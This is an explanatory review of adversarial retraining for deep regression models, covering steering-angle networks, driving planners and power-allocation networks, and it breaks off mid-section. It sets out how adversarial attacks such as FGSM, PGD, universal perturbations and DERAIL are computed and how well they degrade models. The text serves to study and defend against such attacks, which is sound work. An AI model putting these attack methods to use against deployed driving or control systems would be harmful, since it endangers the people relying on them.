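# Adversarial retraining of deep regression models: how it works, how many epochs it takes and whether it restores accuracy under attack

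## How a regression network is attacked and retrained

A deep regression model is a neural network that outputs one or more continuous numbers instead of a class. These models predict the right steering angle for a camera image, a household's electricity use over the next hour, or the working life left in an aircraft engine. Like image classifiers, they are vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to the input. These changes, often too small for a person to notice, can push the predicted number far from the true value. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, or a perturbed sample.

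Adversarial retraining defends against adversarial inputs. An engineer attacks a trained network (the target network), gives each perturbed sample the correct value of the input it came from, and trains a network on the resulting data. The idea and most of the attacks come from image classification. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) found little earlier work on regression. Most of the methods also work for continuous outputs, but regression needs a different definition of a successful attack, and the assumption that a slightly altered input keeps its correct answer is less reliable.

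### The network and its errors

The training data are pairs (x, y), where x is a list of input features, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and y is the correct number. A network with weights θ computes a prediction f(x). Training adjusts θ in many small steps to lower the squared-error loss

L(θ, x, y) = (f(x) − y)²

averaged over the training set. One pass through the whole set is an epoch. The clean error of the finished network is its error on test inputs that nobody has altered. Papers report it as the mean squared error (MSE) or as the square root of that, the RMSE, which has the units of the predicted quantity. An RMSE of 3.8 on house prices in thousands of dollars means a typical miss of roughly $3,800.

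The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x. A perturbation budget ε limits its size, usually by capping the change to each feature at ε. Engineers often rescale features to a standard deviation of 1 before training, in which case a budget of 0.1 lets each feature change by at most a tenth of its standard deviation.

### What counts as a successful attack

A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each class, and an attack succeeds when the perturbed input lands in the wrong region. A regression network has no such regions, and *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) explains how this changes the attack. A large change in a classifier's internal scores can leave the label the same, because it may move the input further from the nearest boundary. In a regression network, any change in the output changes the answer, so the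 attacker makes that change as large as the perturbation budget permits, and there is no natural point at which the attack has succeeded.

*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) copies its definition of an adversarial example from classification. Under this definition, an adversarial example is any input within the perturbation budget whose prediction differs from the original one. Almost any perturbation of a regression network's input meets that condition, even noise that changes only the ninth decimal place of the prediction. The paper's experiments measure the rise in RMSE, which is more informative. For a convolutional network that forecast household power use, RMSE was 19.9% higher under a one-step attack and 25.9% higher under an iterated one.

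Many papers instead count an attack as successful when the output deviates by more than a chosen threshold, but they measure the deviation from different starting points. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, measure from the network's original prediction. They scale steering angles to run from −1 to 1 and count a deviation above 0.3 as a success. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) uses the same form of definition. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which studies networks that read brain signals, measures from the true value y. The attack must push the output to y + t or beyond, for a target t that the attacker fixes in advance. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2022), in *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning*, take the limit from the application. Their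 network divides transmission power among the users of a base station, and an attack succeeds when the allotted powers add up to more than the permitted maximum.

Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on whether its effect is measured against the network's original prediction or the true value. Suppose the correct steering value is 0.1 and the network predicts 0.45. An attack that moves the prediction to 0.1 changes it by 0.35, which is a success under the rule of Deng and colleagues, even though it corrects the network's mistake. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, distinguish the two effects by reporting both the error against the true value and a "fooling error", which is the distance between the predictions before and after the attack.

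A threshold also ignores the size of a deviation, so deviations of 0.31 and 1.5 each count as one success. The success rate depends on the threshold chosen. Deng and colleagues found that the rates of all five of their attacks began to fall once the threshold reached 0.3, so a higher threshold would have made the same networks look safer. Added error against the true value is the better measure for judging retraining because it is in the same units as the clean error.

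A perturbation has to be deliberate to do much harm. Gupta and colleagues perturbed the inputs of a network that estimates the age of abalone, a shellfish, from body measurements. Random noise of size 0.1 left the mean absolute error unchanged at 1.68 to two decimal places. A calculated perturbation of the same size raised it to 2.40.

### Computing the perturbation

The cheapest way to calculate one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss:

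x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack takes one gradient computation. In a linear model, it changes each feature by ε, but its effect on the output grows with the number of features. If the model has n weights of average size m, the output moves by ε·m·n. With 1,000 features, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the output moves by 1.

A deep network is not linear, and its gradient can change direction within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

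xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

"Clip" moves any feature outside the range from x − ε to x + ε to the nearest edge of that range. The method increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because it decreases the negative of the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts the method from a random point inside the budget. The same loop started from x itself is called the basic iterative method (BIM).

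How much PGD's extra steps increase the error depends on the network. Nguyen and Raff compared a single FGSM step of 0.1 with ten PGD steps of 0.025, clipped at 0.1, on networks with one hidden layer. On the Boston house-price data, the MSE rose from 14.7 to 48.3 under FGSM and to 48.9 under PGD. The results are close because the loss of such a network is nearly linear over a small perturbation budget, so one step produces most of the possible increase in error.

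These are white-box attacks, which require the network's weights. An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target.

Some attacks on classifiers need more than a change of loss function before they work on regression. DeepFool, for instance, searches for the nearest class boundary, which a regression model doesn't have. Deng and colleagues left it out for that reason. They also left out the Carlini–Wagner attack, judging it impossible to adapt too, although *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* had already extended it to regression by replacing the boundary with the target y + t.

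Squared error creates a difficulty of its own for an attacker. Its gradient with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = 2(f(x) − y) · ∇ₓf(x)

and the factor f(x) − y is the network's error at that input. Where the prediction is exact the whole gradient is zero, and FGSM returns the input unchanged, however sensitive the network may be there. An error of any size above zero is enough to avoid this, because the sign function discards magnitude. But the problem also reaches imperfect networks. An attacker who does not know the correct value may well put the network's own prediction in its place, and then the factor is zero at every input.

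Balda and colleagues describe this failure and a remedy for it: start from a random point within the budget, where the prediction has usually shifted a little and the gradient is no longer zero. PGD with a random start does this anyway, while BIM does not. They also derive attacks that bypass the gradient of the loss and work from the gradient of the output, ∇ₓf(x), or, for a network with several outputs, from the matrix of all such gradients, the Jacobian. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) likewise sets the attacker the goal of changing the network's own output as much as possible. For a network with one output and a budget per feature, the two candidates are

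x′ = x ± ε · sign(∇ₓf(x))

Gupta and colleagues, who also work from the Jacobian, try both signs and keep the result that lands further from the true value.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put the attacker and the trainer into one formula. With squared error it reads:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε of (f(x + δ) − y)² ]

The bracketed part of the formula finds the worst permitted perturbation of each input for given weights, which is what the attacker wants. The trainer solves the outer part by finding the weights that make this worst case as mild as possible. With ε = 0, the formula is ordinary training. FGSM and PGD solve the bracketed problem only approximately, so training with a weak attack minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss.

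For linear regression the bracket has an exact solution. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, work with the general form, which for a budget per feature becomes

(|y − wᵀx| + ε‖w‖₁)²

where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The worst-case error is the ordinary error plus ε times that sum. A model can therefore fit its data perfectly and still be fragile, if it has large weights that happen to cancel on the training inputs.

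No such formula exists for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues lower the objective by replacing each input with its perturbed version and taking an ordinary training step on it. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, implies that a gradient descent step computed at the worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Real networks and attacks don't meet these conditions, so the case for the method is empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, the loss on perturbed inputs fell steadily throughout training.

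The theorem speaks of the worst perturbation for the current weights. Perturbations computed against some earlier set of weights fall outside it.

### Two ways to retrain

Fixed-set retraining makes the perturbed samples once:

1. Take the target network with its trained weights.
2. Attack it at some or all of the training inputs, and store each perturbed sample with the y of the input it came from.
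3. Train a network on the stored samples, usually together with the clean data, for a chosen number of epochs.

In-loop adversarial training remakes them continually:

1. Draw a small batch of training pairs.
2. Attack the network at those inputs, using its weights at that moment.
3. Update the weights once on the perturbed batch, with or without the clean batch.
4. Repeat for the chosen number of epochs, with new perturbations each time an input comes round again.

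In-loop training tries to optimize the min-max objective. It dates from the start of adversarial training, when Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed their FGSM samples against the current model. Fixed-set retraining solves a simpler problem, ordinary regression on an enlarged data set. Once the weights change, the stored samples may no longer be the worst cases, and the procedure doesn't search for new ones. It takes less computation, though, because it attacks each sample only once.

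Both recipes leave open other choices that can matter as much as the choice between them. One is whether to continue from the target network's weights or start again from random ones. "Retraining" can mean either. Deng and colleagues write of retraining the original model and, in the next sentence, of adding adversarial examples to train a new model.

The mix of clean and perturbed samples is just as open. Goodfellow and colleagues minimise a weighted sum,

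α · (loss on x) + (1 − α) · (loss on x′)

with α = 0.5. (This α is a mixing weight and has nothing to do with PGD's step size.) They say frankly that 0.5 was an initial guess that worked well enough. Mądry and colleagues train on perturbed inputs alone. The trainer must also settle on a budget, and here Nguyen and Raff point to an assumption implicit in most earlier work, that the defender knows the attacker's ε.

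Regression differs most from classification in how perturbed samples are labelled. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the perturbed sample can keep its class. Goodfellow and colleagues describe keeping the label as a heuristic that copies labels from nearby points. A continuous target, however, generally changes when its inputs change. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge in a footnote that keeping the original target y is not strictly correct, but they do so because the function that generated the data is unknown.

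Whether the old label is right depends on what the perturbation represents. If someone falsifies an engine's sensor readings, the engine's wear hasn't changed, so the old label is still correct. If the perturbation represents a real change in the engine, the old label is slightly wrong, and retraining on it teaches the network to ignore real differences.

In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) define adversarial risk on the view that an attack falsifies the input but leaves the true value unchanged. They take the largest value of (f(x′) − g(x))² over all inputs x′ within a radius r of x, where f is the model and g is the true function, and average it over x. At r = 0 this is the ordinary squared-error risk. They also cite their earlier result on the best guarantee that any method can offer. For reasonably smooth g, it contains a term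 of order r², which no amount of training data removes. A network that follows g has to respond to its inputs, so falsifying an input can change its output. A regression model therefore can't be both fully accurate and fully robust, except where the true function is flat.

### An example with two weights

A simple example is a network with two inputs and no hidden layer, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on data in which x₁ = x₂ = y always holds. The inputs might be readings from two thermometers in one room, and y the room's temperature. The weights (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5) both fit these data exactly, because 3y − 2y = y and 0.5y + 0.5y = y. The clean error is zero for both, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

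An attack can shift the output by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). With ε = 0.1, that is 0.5 for the weights (3, −2), five times the 0.1 for the weights (0.5, 0.5).

A network with weights (3, −2) predicts the correct value of 1 for the input (1, 1). Because the error is zero, plain FGSM on the squared error finds a zero gradient and leaves the input unchanged. The gradient of the output is (3, −2), and its signs show that raising x₁ and lowering x₂ increases the prediction. Changing each by 0.1 gives the input (1.1, 0.9) and the output 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5. PGD reaches the same input from a suitable random start. At (1.02, 0.97), for example, the prediction is 1.12, so the error is no longer zero, and two steps of 0.05 with clipping lead to (1.1, 0.9).

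Now apply fixed-set retraining. Store (1.1, 0.9) with the label 1 and train on it together with the clean point (1, 1). An exact fit requires

1.1w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 1

and the only solution is (0.5, 0.5). At (1.1, 0.9) the retrained network outputs 0.55 + 0.45 = 1, so its error there is zero. An attacker who starts again with the new weights will instead raise both inputs, to (1.1, 1.1), and get an output of 1.1 and an error of 0.1.

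In this example, the input (1.1, 0.9) is an old attack, which the attacker made against the network before retraining. The input (1.1, 1.1) is a fresh attack, made against the retrained network. A proper experiment would make both from test data, but this example uses one point for everything. Published evaluations differ in which of the two attacks they use, and the choice can change the conclusion about whether retraining restores accuracy.

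Retraining cannot reduce the remaining error of 0.1 while still fitting the data exactly. Any exact fit needs w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the absolute weights sum to at least 1 and the error under a fresh attack is at least 0.1. Nothing in the data indicates that the output should be 1 when both thermometers read 1.1. In-loop training could not do better either. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when a linear model has more weights than data points and the attack budget is below a certain threshold, the min-max objective selects an exact fit with the smallest norm. For the single training point (1, 1), that threshold is 1, ten times the budget here.

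The good outcome depends on also training on the clean point. If the engineer trains on the stored sample alone, one equation has to determine two weights, and gradient descent settles on the solution nearest its starting weights.

| Retraining data | Starting weights | Final weights | Clean error | Error on old attack | Error on fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (3, −2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
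| Clean and perturbed point | Any | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Perturbed point only | (0, 0) | (0.54, 0.45) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Perturbed point only | (3, −2) | (2.73, −2.22) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.99 |

All three retrained networks in the table have zero error on the old attack, but the one that continued from (3, −2) without clean data is about twice as vulnerable as it was before retraining. A new attack at (0.9, 1.1) drives its output to 0.01, where the correct value is 1. Testing only on the stored perturbation would not reveal this.

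### The recovered share

Papers on retraining report errors in different units and on different scales, so a comparison between them needs a common measure. The recovered share is this reference's own yardstick:

recovered share = (attacked error before retraining − attacked error after) ÷ (attacked error before retraining − original clean error)

The denominator is the error that the attack added to the original network, and the numerator is the part of that error that retraining removed. A share of 1 is full recovery, 0 is none, and a negative share means retraining increased the error. The two-weight network that ended at (0.5, 0.5) scores 1 on the old attack and (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (0.5 − 0) = 0.8 on the fresh one. The network that ended at (2.73, −2.22) scores 1 on the old attack and −0.98 on the fresh one.

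The share of the added error that a defence removes depends on the error measure. Nguyen and Raff's results are an example, although their defence is a smoothness penalty during training and involves no retraining on perturbed samples. On the Boston house prices, PGD raised the undefended network's MSE from 14.7 to 48.9, and the defended network had an MSE of 25.0 under attack. The share is 0.70 when calculated from MSE and 0.63 when calculated from its square root, RMSE.

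The share of the attack's added error that retraining removes can also exceed 1. On data about murders in American communities, the undefended network had an MSE of 1,840 on clean inputs and 2,010 under PGD, while the defended network had 252 and 287. The share is about 10 because the attack added little error and most of the gain came from a better fit to the data.

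## Steering-angle networks retrained on five kinds of attack

Networks that steer a car from a camera image were an early target for attacks on regression. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) perturbed 100 road images from a public contest run by the online school Udacity. The squared error of the predicted steering angle rose 2.4-fold on the median image, more than 20-fold on a tenth of the images and 69-fold on the worst. They tested no defence and called the problem open.

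A year later, Deng and colleagues attacked three steering networks in five ways, using images from the same contest. They tried four defences, including fixed-set retraining. Retraining clearly weakened only one attack, which was already the weakest.

### The networks and the attacks

The training set has 33,805 frames from a camera at the front of a vehicle, and the test set has 5,614. The smallest network is Nvidia's DAVE-2, with 6.3 million weights and a clean RMSE of 0.1055 on the steering scale of −1 to 1. Epoch, an entry in the Udacity contest, has 33.6 million weights and an RMSE of 0.0962. The largest is VGG16, an image classifier that Deng and colleagues adapted by replacing its last layer. It has 68.2 million weights and an RMSE of 0.0906. Always predicting "straight ahead" would give an RMSE of 0.207, roughly twice that of the networks. The success threshold of 0.3 is about three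 times the networks' RMSE, and Deng and colleagues chose it partly because a deviation of that size visibly turns the car the wrong way.

The capital letter distinguishes the Epoch network from an epoch in the usual sense. For example, Chernikova and colleagues trained their version of the Epoch network for 50 epochs.

The five attacks differ in how they search for a perturbation and in how large it can be. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

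- IT-FGSM takes five small gradient-sign steps towards a chosen wrong output, with ε set to 0.01.
- Opt, the optimisation attack, spends up to 100 steps looking for a small perturbation that moves the prediction to 0.3 above its original value.
- Opt_uni works through the whole data set in the same way, but builds one universal perturbation that it adds to every image.
- AdvGAN trains a second network, a generator, to produce a perturbation for each image. It may change a pixel by up to 0.3.
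- AdvGAN_uni trains a generator to produce one perturbation for all images.

Before any defence, IT-FGSM succeeded on 59.2% of images against Epoch, 31.8% against DAVE-2 and 16.2% against VGG16. The other four attacks each succeeded on more than 90% of images against every network.

### The retraining

For each network, Deng and colleagues made five training sets, each combining the road images with adversarial examples from one attack. They trained a network on each set, which gave 15 retrained networks. They weighted clean and perturbed samples equally, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. They never trained a network on several attacks together.

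The paper gives no epoch count for the retraining, so readers can't tell from the results whether longer training would have helped or whether some of the networks had already trained for too long.

They also do not state whether they remade the attacks against the retrained networks. For AdvGAN, they probably did. In their transfer experiment, AdvGAN perturbations made on one of the three networks succeeded against another at most 2.5% of the time, whereas AdvGAN succeeded against the retrained networks at least 98.3% of the time. Stored perturbations would be unlikely to succeed that often against networks that had just trained on similar perturbations with the correct answers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a retrained network has the same architecture as its original, and perhaps the same starting weights, so perturbations should carry over to it more easily than to a different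 network. For IT-FGSM, whose success rate did fall, the figures are equally consistent with stored and fresh attacks.

### What changed, and what did not

Each cell in the table gives an attack's success rate in per cent before retraining and then after retraining on that attack's own examples. The brackets give the lowest and highest rates across all five retrained versions of the network.

| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
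|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 59.2 → 39.3 (39.3–53.2) | 31.8 → 12.0 (11.2–16.0) | 16.2 → 5.8 (3.1–7.3) |
| Opt | 91.2 → 90.3 (90.3–96.8) | 99.3 → 90.3 (90.3–99.6) | 95.8 → 100 (96.8–100) |
| Opt_uni | 99.9 → 100 (100) | 99.9 → 100 (100) | 99.9 → 100 (99.9–100) |
| AdvGAN | 99.5 → 99.8 (99.8–100) | 99.5 → 99.8 (99.7–99.8) | 98.0 → 99.8 (98.3–99.8) |
| AdvGAN_uni | 99.8 → 99.3 (99.1–99.6) | 96.4 → 89.5 (89.5–96.3) | 96.3 → 91.8 (91.8–99.2) |

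Very small differences mean little here, because Deng and colleagues report AdvGAN's success rate against the undefended Epoch network as 100% in one place and 99.5% in another.

IT-FGSM became less successful against all 15 retrained networks, whichever attack had supplied the extra examples. Examples from other attacks sometimes reduced its success more than its own did. On VGG16, its success rate fell to 5.8% after retraining on IT-FGSM examples and to 3.1% after retraining on AdvGAN examples. On DAVE-2, Opt_uni examples worked slightly better than IT-FGSM examples. These results do not fit well with Deng and colleagues' explanation that the network learns the features of the adversarial examples. Some of the improvement may come from retraining on a larger, noisier data set, whatever the kind of noise.

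A control that retrained the same networks for the same time on unperturbed images alone could have separated the two effects. *RiskStage* (2026) includes a control of this kind in a related experiment. It fine-tunes driving models on dangerous traffic scenes that a generator built from ordinary ones, with dangerous scenes making up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training scenes. The 0% group trains on ordinary scenes that have gone through the same rendering software, so any gain beyond that group's comes from the danger in the scenes.

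The success rate of the optimisation attack (Opt) on DAVE-2 fell from 99.3% to 90.3% at best, after retraining on examples generated by Opt itself. On VGG16 it rose under every augmentation, and the same kind of retraining raised it the most, to 100%. This may be partly because Opt looks for a perturbation that shifts the prediction by 0.3, while a shift counts as a success only above 0.3. On an image that Deng and colleagues use as an illustration, Opt moved Epoch's prediction from −0.042 to 0.267, a deviation of 0.309. If most of its deviations are that close to the threshold, a slight change in how precisely the search ends could move the success rate by several points without any real change in the network's robustness.

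For the universal optimisation attack, the threshold could instead hide an improvement. On the same image, Opt_uni caused a deviation of 0.716. If retraining had halved that to 0.358, the attack would still have counted as a success. The success rate of about 100% therefore shows that the attack could still cause large errors, but not that the errors stayed the same size. Deng and colleagues report no RMSE under attack, so the share of the added error that retraining removed can't be calculated.

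Clean RMSE fell in seven of the retrained networks and rose in eight. VGG16 retrained on AdvGAN examples had the lowest clean error of all, 0.0788, down 13% from 0.0906. It also had the lowest success rate for IT-FGSM, but AdvGAN itself succeeded against it on 99.8% of images, up from 98.0%. DAVE-2 got worse under all five augmentations, by as much as 10% (0.1055 to 0.1162). The Epoch network improved under three and got worse under two. One possible reason is size, since DAVE-2 has less than a tenth of VGG16's weights with which to fit both clean and adversarial images. This is a guess, because there are only three networks and one reported result for each pairing of network and attack.

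Deng and colleagues conclude that retraining and defensive distillation are effective "to some extent" against only IT-FGSM and the optimisation attack. (Defensive distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one's internal outputs as well as its predictions.) This is fair for IT-FGSM but overstates the effect of retraining on the optimisation attack, whose success rate fell in only five of the 15 retrained networks and rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points across all 15. In their earlier discussion, they credit only distillation with reducing that attack's success. They also leave AdvGAN_uni out of their conclusion, although its success rate fell in 11 of the 15 networks and by an average of 1.1 points. Retraining on AdvGAN_uni's own examples lowered its success rate on all three networks, by 6.9 points on DAVE-2. None of these reductions would make a car safe, since AdvGAN_uni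 still succeeded on about nine images in ten at best.

Even against IT-FGSM, distillation worked better than retraining. It cut the attack's success rate on Epoch from about 60% to nearly 10%, while retraining cut it to 39.3%. Feature squeezing tries to detect attacks without changing the network. It compares the prediction on an image with the prediction on a simplified copy, which has fewer colours or some smoothing, and flags the image if the two differ too much. At the best setting, it detected 78% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of normal images. Deng and colleagues recommend using several defences together.

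### Why training on one attack may not cover another

In the two-weight example, one stored perturbation and the clean point together fixed both weights. An image network has far more weights, so a stored perturbation constrains it far less. Suppose the steering value is f(x) = wᵀx, and every perturbed training image carries the same universal perturbation v. To fit the clean and the perturbed images with the same labels, the weights must satisfy

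wᵀ(x + v) = wᵀx, and therefore wᵀv = 0

This is a single equation, so it removes only one degree of freedom from a linear model's weights. There would be 49,152 weights if the model took the same input as the networks of Deng and colleagues, which use colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. Retraining cancels v, but a new attack can still use almost any other direction. Deep networks are not linear, but the same reasoning could explain why Opt_uni still succeeded on every image after networks had trained on its examples.

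The size of the perturbation also matters. IT-FGSM uses an ε of 0.01, while AdvGAN may change a pixel by 0.3. Training on IT-FGSM examples does not expose a network to changes thirty times as large.

A perturbation can also be hard for a network to ignore because of its content. When Deng and colleagues magnified the AdvGAN perturbations, they saw shapes like the yellow and white lane markings in the original image. A steering network has to respond to lane markings, so it can't learn to disregard them as it might disregard noise. Deng and colleagues use this resemblance to explain why distillation failed. Distillation smooths the network's gradients, which hampers attacks that follow those gradients image by image. The resemblance explains the failure of retraining at least as plausibly.

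Research on classifiers gives mixed support to the idea that each defence covers only its own attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests this idea with two very different attacks on malware detectors. PGD slightly changes every pixel of an image of the program, while MalGuise alters a few parts of the program itself and keeps its structure intact. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD, and training against PGD gave no consistent protection from MalGuise. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trains detectors of faked video on two attacks and tests them on a third. Robustness depended heavily on how closely the training attacks matched the test attack, but a wider mix of training attacks did help against unseen ones.

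In experiments reported in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), training on Gabor noise, a striped pattern, improved robustness to several other families of perturbation, while training on JPEG compression reduced it. Retraining the steering networks on all five attacks together might therefore have worked better than retraining on each separately, or some attacks might have cancelled the benefit of others.

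### Remaking the attacks during training

In-loop adversarial training avoids stale perturbations by attacking the current weights at every step. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, applied it to networks that predict the curvature of the road ahead from a camera image. They compared a small convolutional network with several variants, including a larger version and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attack was an iterated FGSM with budgets from 0 to 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Each network trained for 900,000 steps on batches of 64 images.

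The networks then drove in a simulator, where the researchers counted how often the car left the road. Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 runs without a crash in summer and winter conditions, which the training data covered. At the larger training budgets, no network could drive safely. The large convolutional network and the transformer tolerated heavy adversarial training best, but none of the adversarially trained networks could handle autumn or night scenes, which were absent from the training data.

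The simulated runs contained no attacks, so the crash counts measure only how much the defence harms normal driving. Lechner and colleagues measured its benefit under attack on a different task, recognising hand gestures that control a robot. ResNet50, a standard network, classified 2.3% of attacked images correctly after ordinary training and 77.0% after adversarial training with a budget of 4. Its accuracy on clean test images fell from 93.5% to 68.6%, well below the 90% or so that the robot needs to work acceptably.

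The driving result is also a reason to be cautious about the clean RMSE figures of Deng and colleagues. They calculated RMSE on recorded frames, where an error in one frame doesn't affect the next. In a moving car, a steering error changes what the camera sees and later errors build on it, so a network that loses little accuracy on recorded frames can still drive much worse.

Newer end-to-end driving models are harder to train in this way because they do more than predict a steering value. They combine modules in one network to detect the road and other vehicles, predict how those vehicles will move, and plan the car's path. Adversarial training of such models had received little attention before 2024, when a module-wise version appeared. It perturbs the inputs of the separate modules as well as the camera images, choosing perturbations that raise the loss of the whole system rather than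 that of one module. It also adjusts the weight of each module's loss during training so that the fastest-learning modules do not dominate. In tests on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, it protected the models better than conventional adversarial training did.

*RiskStage* uses dangerous behaviour by other road users, rather than altered pixels, as the attack. It has 549 such scenes for training and 119 for testing. Fine-tuning on the training scenes could lower the collision rates of all three driving models on the test scenes, compared with the 0% control, and improve their driving in a separate simulator. These scenes avoid the labelling problem that regression has with perturbed inputs, because when another car cuts in, the correct path changes and the training data can show the new one. However, the test scenes are fixed, so the result does not show how the fine-tuned models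 would do against scenes built specifically to defeat them.

### Newer attacks and the defences against them

Retraining the steering networks clearly succeeded only against IT-FGSM, and later attacks on driving models show that a weak gradient attack reveals little about a model's robustness. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), PGD harmed networks that plan a car's path far more than single-step FGSM did. PGD often shifted the end of the planned path by more than 5 metres, and by nearly 8 metres at complex intersections.

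Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *UniAda*, also found a large gap between FGSM and a stronger attack, especially in steering. Their attack searches for one perturbation that misleads both steering and speed on every frame of a short driving video. The two goals can compete, and the search may make quick progress on speed while steering hardly changes, so UniAda keeps shifting emphasis to whichever goal is lagging. It makes 250 passes over the video, called epochs in the paper, which adjust the perturbation but not the driving network's weights.

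The UniAda tests used 14 videos and three driving networks, with a maximum change per pixel of 2 out of 255 in simulated videos and 5 in real ones. Against a network called CILRS, UniAda shifted steering by an average of 29.2° and speed by 22.3 km/h. Under the same limit, FGSM shifted steering by only 1.0° but speed by 10.8 km/h. A test with FGSM alone would have made the steering of CILRS look almost immune to attack.

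Zhang and colleagues adopt the threshold rule of Deng and colleagues, but they count only deviations in the direction the attacker intended and report rates at several thresholds. Against CILRS, UniAda moved steering by more than 3.5° on 96.3% of frames and by more than 28° on 45.4%. Against MotionTransformer, the only network they tested on real videos, the rates were 33.5% and 5.3%, and the average shift was 3.54°. MotionTransformer also takes as input a record of how objects move between frames, which the attack did not alter, and this may explain part of its resistance. They tested no defence, so it is unknown whether retraining would reduce these errors.

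Many current driving models score a fixed list of candidate paths and follow the one with the highest score, rather than computing a path by regression alone. A small change in the scores can therefore switch the car to a very different path. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacks this choice with a method called DERAIL, which uses PGD to push the car towards rushing forward, drifting sideways or braking abruptly. On a planner called DiffusionDrive, DERAIL raised the collision rate from 1.0% to 38.4%. Ordinary PGD, which raises the model's training loss, took it only to 9.1% in the same setting. Adversarial training normally uses perturbations that raise the training loss, so a planner could learn to withstand those without being trained on the ones that cause the most collisions.

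Bouzidi and colleagues see signs of partial protection in one planner, GTRS-Aug, which had trained on altered images. When they put an adversarial patch on nearby vehicles, its driving score fell by 10.2%, the smallest drop among the four planners. But that comparison comes from a single drive in which collision rates change in steps of 8.3 percentage points, which suggests about 12 scenes. GTRS-Aug had the second-largest drop of the four over a much larger set of drives. It had no visible protection against pixel perturbations, which raised its collision rate from 9.5% to 45.0%. They propose a separate safety check between the planner's choice and the car's controls.

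Secrecy is another defence. Deng and colleagues found that perturbations made on one steering network succeeded against another only about 4% of the time on average, and they advise manufacturers to keep their models confidential. Zhang and colleagues also found that their perturbations transferred poorly between networks. A later result weakens the case for secrecy. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that perturbations made on adversarially trained image classifiers transfer better than those made on ordinary ones. If steering networks behave the same way, an attacker could retrain a substitute network and use it to attack a secret one more effectively. Deng and colleagues' low transfer rates all come from networks with ordinary training.

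*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that need no access to the driving model. The attacks blurred the camera images, added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, or inserted ghost objects while two driving models steered through a simulated town. Driving scores fell by up to 99% in tests on a single route of 1,130 metres. The paper's defence does not retrain the driving model. It adds a detector that compares overlapping camera views and successive frames for inconsistencies, so that the car can raise an alarm or stop safely. The detector learns to sort images into normal ones and the three kinds of attack, so it may miss a fourth kind, just as a retrained model may fail against attacks that were not in its training.

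## Networks that allocate transmission power in mobile networks

In 2022, Manoj and colleagues applied fixed-set retraining to networks that divide a base station's transmission power among its users. It worked much better on this smaller regression problem than on the steering networks of Deng and colleagues, where it did little. In the least favourable case they report, retraining cut the success rate of the strongest attacks from 91% to between 20% and 25%.

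### The task and the attack

A base station with many antennas can serve several phones at once on the same frequencies, a technique called massive MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output). The station must set the transmission power for each phone. Raising the power for one phone strengthens its signal but increases interference for the others. The best allocation in this task maximises the product of all users' signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratios while keeping each station within a limit of 500 milliwatts. Standard optimisation methods can find this allocation, but they may be too slow to keep up with moving users.

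Sanguinetti, Zappone and Debbah (2018), in *Deep Learning Power Allocation in Massive MIMO*, therefore trained networks to imitate the optimiser. Their simulation has four square cells, 250 metres on a side, each with one base station and five users. Each network takes both coordinates of each of the 20 users, 40 numbers in total, and outputs the powers for the five users in one cell. A sixth output predicts the sum of those powers, which helps the network stay within the power limit.

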